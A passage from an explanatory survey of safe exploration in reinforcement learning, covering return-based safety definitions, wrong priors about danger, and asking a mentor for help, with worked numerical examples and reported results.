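| Safe demonstrations | Stays within demonstrated totals | About 200 demonstrations in the driving test | A feature is missing or a demonstration was unsafe |

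An agent whose prior comes from earlier tasks explores normally in an unvisited state, because all the actions there start with the same prior value and none is below average. Earlier tasks therefore give the weakest protection against anything new. The teacher, the cautious policy and CoCoRL restrict the agent in unfamiliar situations, but none of them lets it determine whether a particular unfamiliar thing is dangerous.

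A language model can often tell harmless unfamiliar things from dangerous ones, and it covers far more situations with far less effort. But its mistakes are harder to detect, because a wrong rating looks like a right one. It is probably safest to use these ratings to add restrictions or to decide which unfamiliar action the agent should try first, with a cautious policy ready to take over. The other sources can also be combined. Wendl and colleagues list learning from safe demonstrations, with CoCoRL as an example, among the ways to obtain the cautious policy that SOOPER needs.

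## What if the prior is wrong, or safety does not belong to single actions?

The methods described so far need a roughly correct prior, but a prior can miss a real danger or exaggerate one. Most of them also evaluate the safety of each state-action pair separately, although the same action in the same state can be harmless in one plan and fatal in another.

### Safety as the ability to return

Moldovan and Abbeel argue that safety belongs to whole policies, and they give counter-examples to three simpler definitions.

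The simplest way to define safety is to label each state-action pair safe or unsafe. In one example, two policies start with the same action and pass through the same next state. One leaves the agent at least an 80% chance of getting home. The other then repeats a different action and always ends with the agent in a state it can't leave. The shared first action therefore has no correct label. Forbidding only the later action doesn't work when the danger comes from repetition. Suppose each crossing of a bridge carries a 1% chance of collapse and the designer accepts a total risk of 5%. Five crossings carry a risk of 4.9% and six carry 5.9%, so the same action is acceptable for the first five crossings but not for the sixth.

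Under another definition, a trip is safe if a way back exists. Moldovan and Abbeel describe two equally likely worlds, each with a different route back. The agent knows that a way back exists in both worlds, but it doesn't know which world it is in, so it may choose the wrong route.

A designer who checks safety in a single model that uses the average transition probabilities can mistake an unsafe action for a safe one. Suppose the only way out of a pit is a door that is equally likely to be unlocked or locked for good. In the average model, every push has a 50% chance of opening the door, so ten pushes almost always get the agent out, but its actual chance of getting out is 50% however often it pushes.

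Moldovan and Abbeel avoid all three problems by defining safety as the ability to return. An outbound policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

P(the agent gets back to its home state) ≥ δ

when the agent follows the outbound policy until a random recall time and the return policy from then on. The probability averages over the agent's beliefs about which world it is in, and the same return policy has to serve in all of them. The definition covers damage that strands the agent, but it can miss damage to anything else. A robot that breaks a vase and drives home has returned safely, unless the description of "home" includes an intact vase.

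Moldovan and Abbeel also prove that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists under this definition is NP-hard. They therefore plan with the average model after all, but subtract a penalty for uncertainty about each transition, which gives a lower bound on the true chance of return. For a move that either always works or never does, and works with probability p, the penalty is 2p(1 − p). If the door is 80% likely to be unlocked, the penalty is 0.32 per push, and the estimated chance v of getting out satisfies v = 0.8 + 0.2v − 0.32. This gives v = 0.6, so the method estimates a 40% chance of being stuck when the true chance is 20%. Moldovan and Abbeel report the same twofold overestimate in one of their grid worlds.

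They tested the method on a simulated Mars rover that could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. The prior was on the height of the terrain, which determines where the rover can go. It came from satellite data and used no demonstrations. The table shows how much each rover reduced its uncertainty about the map in 15,000 steps.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) | Planning time per step |
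|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The rover with no safety requirement learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that had to meet the 0.98 level only in the average model did just as badly. Caution helped exploration here, although the results come from a single map and the rover had to replan after every step.

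### When a label on each pair is enough

A label can still work if the state records what matters about the past. If the state includes the number of crossings so far, the designer can permit another crossing after four and forbid it after five. Wendl and colleagues similarly add the harm already done in an episode to the forecast. The state may also have to include what the agent has learned, since pushing an untested door is different from pushing one that has already failed to open. But recording the past multiplies the number of states. With 20 bridges and six possible counts for each, every location becomes about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ states.

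The label must also assume something about what the agent does next. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines an action as trap-free in a given state if the agent can do as well in the long run after taking it as it could have before. This definition assumes the best possible behaviour afterwards, so it gives every state-action pair a definite label in a known environment with a finite number of states.

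This suits a designer who wants to forbid every avoidable permanent loss. If staying at home is just as good in the long run, the set excludes an action with even a 1% chance of stranding the agent. A designer who accepts some total risk needs to keep a running total of the risk taken or limit the risk of the whole policy.

### Underrated and overrated dangers

However the designer defines safety, the prior can be wrong in two directions, with very different consequences. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, using a choice between two actions. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and the other gives the same reward with probability 0.3. In a "risky" world, the action with the higher chance of reward also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The agents had a prior over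 which action was more likely to give the reward and whether the world was risky, but no demonstrations.

The reported losses imply that each run had 100 turns and that the chance of catastrophe was 1% per try. In a risky world, the tempting action averages 0.7 − 10 = −9.3, which is 9.6 less than the alternative. In a safe world, avoiding it gives up only 0.4 per turn. An agent that knows which action normally gives more reward should therefore avoid the tempting action once the probability of a risky world exceeds 0.4 / (0.4 + 9.6), or 0.04.

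The two errors also produce different evidence. An agent that starts with a 0.01 probability of danger in a risky world takes the tempting action. Each harmless try multiplies its odds of danger by 0.99, making it slightly more confident that the action is safe, and only a catastrophe can raise its estimate of the danger. An agent that starts at 0.05 in a safe world takes the other action, which gives the same reward in both worlds, so its belief stays at 0.05 and it loses 0.4 per turn for as long as it runs.

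The table shows results for agents that always chose the action with the best estimate. The "worst case" agent planned for whichever world was worse, without assigning a probability to the risky world.

| Worlds that were risky | Prior probability of risk | Catastrophe rate | Median loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.99 | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Worst case | 4% | 9.6 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 1.5% | 0.4 |
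| 1% | Worst case | 0% | 39.6 |

The median loss of 609.6 corresponds to trying the trapped action about 64 times. Thompson sampling, in which the agent acts on a hypothesis drawn at random from its beliefs, barely helped, with 64.5% of runs ending in catastrophe. In the mostly safe worlds, the worst-case agent typically took the poorer action on 99 of 100 turns.

Aryal and colleagues present this as support for infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which an agent can treat hypotheses as possible without giving them probabilities. But the calculation above suggests that an ordinary prior of 0.05 would have given much the same protection. The prior doesn't have to be accurate, as long as it is on the right side of the threshold.

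An agent that starts with a very low probability that the ground is bad may need several accidents to learn that it is. Suppose accidents happen on 1% of crossings of good ground and 30% of crossings of bad ground. Each accident multiplies the odds of bad ground by 30, so an agent that starts with a probability of one in a million reaches only 45% after four accidents in a row. If the prior probability is exactly zero, no number of accidents will change it.

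An exaggerated fear can last because a cautious agent avoids the actions that would give it evidence against the fear, as the explorer on the slippery bridge did when it kept repeating its first choice. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show that correct Bayesian reasoning doesn't prevent this. In their example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, with a prior probability of one half that the change never comes. Early on, testing the second action is worthwhile. But if the agent tests it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will ever give a reward falls to 1/103. The expected loss from another test is then greater than the expected gain, so the agent never tries again, even if the change comes at step 101.

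A demonstration can break this deadlock without risk to the agent, because seeing someone else take the feared action is strong evidence that it is safe.

Without a demonstrator, the agent can still learn a little at a time if danger grows gradually. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) consider an agent that can either do nothing, for a reward of 0, or follow an existing policy that works in familiar situations. The agent learns nothing about the policy when it does nothing. They assume that the policy's reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from familiar situations. If L is 2 and the reward is positive at the starting point, the reward three units away can't be below −6, so a mistake there does limited harm. Their agent acts only within a trusted region and stops wherever the evidence already shows harm.

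Liaw and Plaut prove that the algorithm's average loss per step shrinks towards zero when situations come from a fixed distribution. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee this if every situation is far from familiar ones, in which case the agent must either risk disaster or do nothing for ever. In their proof, the distance from familiar situations grows with the length of the task.

### Why an agent can't safely try everything

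Many learning theorists want an agent that eventually performs as well as possible from its current position, in any environment a computer could simulate. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent guaranteed to do this will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose the ability to bring about its own destruction. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent in the real world could lose that ability only by losing most of its others too.

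The proof begins with a course of action that the agent has stopped trying. Some possible environment matches everything the agent has seen so far but pays the maximum reward forever if the agent tries that course of action once more. An agent that must do well in every environment can't ignore this one, so it has to try again. The same argument applies after every attempt, so the agent tries every course of action infinitely often. If one of them has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 attempts.

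The theorem assumes that the real environment never offers near-perfect reward forever, since an agent that found such a state could stop exploring. It also doesn't specify how long destruction takes. In practice, the theorem means that a safe agent must leave some possibilities untested and use its prior to choose which. Cohen and colleagues accept that a Bayesian agent that stops exploring may be behaving reasonably. One of them recalls that as a child he wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but decided not to test it.

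### Asking for help

Kosoy starts from two worlds, each with two actions, a and b. In one world, a gives a reward of 1 every time and b leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the other world, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can't find out safely, so no algorithm does well in both.

In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can hand a decision to an adviser and watch what the adviser does. The adviser must meet two conditions in every state. It never takes an action that enters a trap, and it takes a long-run optimal action with probability greater than some ε, which can be small. The agent starts with a uniform prior over N hypotheses, each of which describes both the transition probabilities and the adviser's behaviour. It then works as follows:

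1. Draw a hypothesis at random according to the current beliefs, and follow its best policy for a fixed number of steps.
2. Before each action, check every hypothesis still on the list. If any of them implies that the adviser would never take this action here, delegate the decision.
3. Update the beliefs on everything that happens, including the adviser's choices, and drop any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

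In the two-world example, for each action there is a world in which the adviser would never take it, so the agent delegates. If the adviser takes a, the agent can rule out the world where a is a trap and carry on alone. One demonstration is enough because the agent delegates at the point where it needs the information.

Kosoy proves a bound on regret, the difference between the agent's expected reward and that of the best policy. If the agent plans over 16 times as many steps, the bound on its average regret per step halves. It delegates roughly twice as many decisions to its adviser, so the share it delegates falls to about an eighth. The agent can also outperform its adviser, who only needs to act optimally some of the time.

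The bound is weak for realistic problems. It grows roughly as N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses, and falls so slowly as the agent plans further ahead that the number of steps needed for a useful guarantee grows as N⁶. With ten hypotheses, N⁶ is a million, so unless the unspecified constant is very small, the guarantee is useful only when the agent plans over millions of steps. The bound also requires the true world to be among the hypotheses. The agent assumes that the adviser never enters a trap, so if the adviser enters one even once, the agent could discard the true hypothesis and treat the trap as safe.

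Later work drops the list of hypotheses. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, show that, in general, an algorithm must either constantly ask a mentor for help or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. They also show that an algorithm can avoid both when the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the usual sense.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that must also earn a high reward, in environments with infinitely many states. The agent works out its default action, then looks for the most similar state in which it asked for help and the mentor took that action. If that state is too different from the current one, the agent asks for help again. This replaces a prior over dangers with an assumption that advice for one state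 is nearly as good in a similar state.

Plaut and colleagues prove that both the regret, measured against the mentor, and the number of questions grow more slowly than the number of steps T. Both grow as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Ignoring constants, a million steps would take about 32,000 questions with one dimension and about 530,000 with ten. The agent must also measure similarity perfectly, which amounts to always recognising an unfamiliar situation. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

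Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which hands over to a mentor more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost stops handing over. Mentee doesn't need a finite number of states, but it requires an idealised Bayesian calculation over all computable environments.

These methods rely much less on the prior and much more on the person giving advice. That suits surgery or driving, where a qualified person may already be present, but it is a poor fit for an agent in a place that nobody understands.

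### Checking the policy against a limit

A designer can also test what the agent has learned before letting it act. In *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017), the designer marks certain states as unsafe and limits the probability of reaching one within a given number of steps. The limit applies to the whole policy, as Moldovan and Abbeel recommend, and doesn't depend on a prior over rewards.

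Their example shows why demonstrations alone are not enough. On an 8 × 8 grid where 20% of moves go in a random direction, the expert's policy had a 24.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps. None of the 10,000 demonstrations entered one, so they must have been selected for success. A standard learner inferred a reward function that rewarded reaching the goal but gave unsafe cells similar rewards to their neighbours, and the learner's policy had an 82.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell.

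Zhou and Li add a model checker, a program that calculates the probability of reaching an unsafe state under a given policy. If this probability exceeds the limit, the program returns a counterexample, a set of paths to unsafe states whose combined probability already exceeds the limit. These paths serve as demonstrations of failure, which no expert would want to give, and the learner looks for reward weights that keep its behaviour close to the expert's and far from those paths.

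With a limit of 20%, the new policy had a 19.0% chance of entering an unsafe cell. With a limit of 5%, the chance was 4.2%, which made the policy far safer than the expert. For some limits no acceptable policy exists, so the designer must relax the limit or change the task.

The check is reliable only if the model checker has the true transition probabilities and a complete list of unsafe states. The agents on the slippery bridge didn't know those probabilities. If the designers of the village robot had left mud off the list, a policy that drove through mud would have passed the check.
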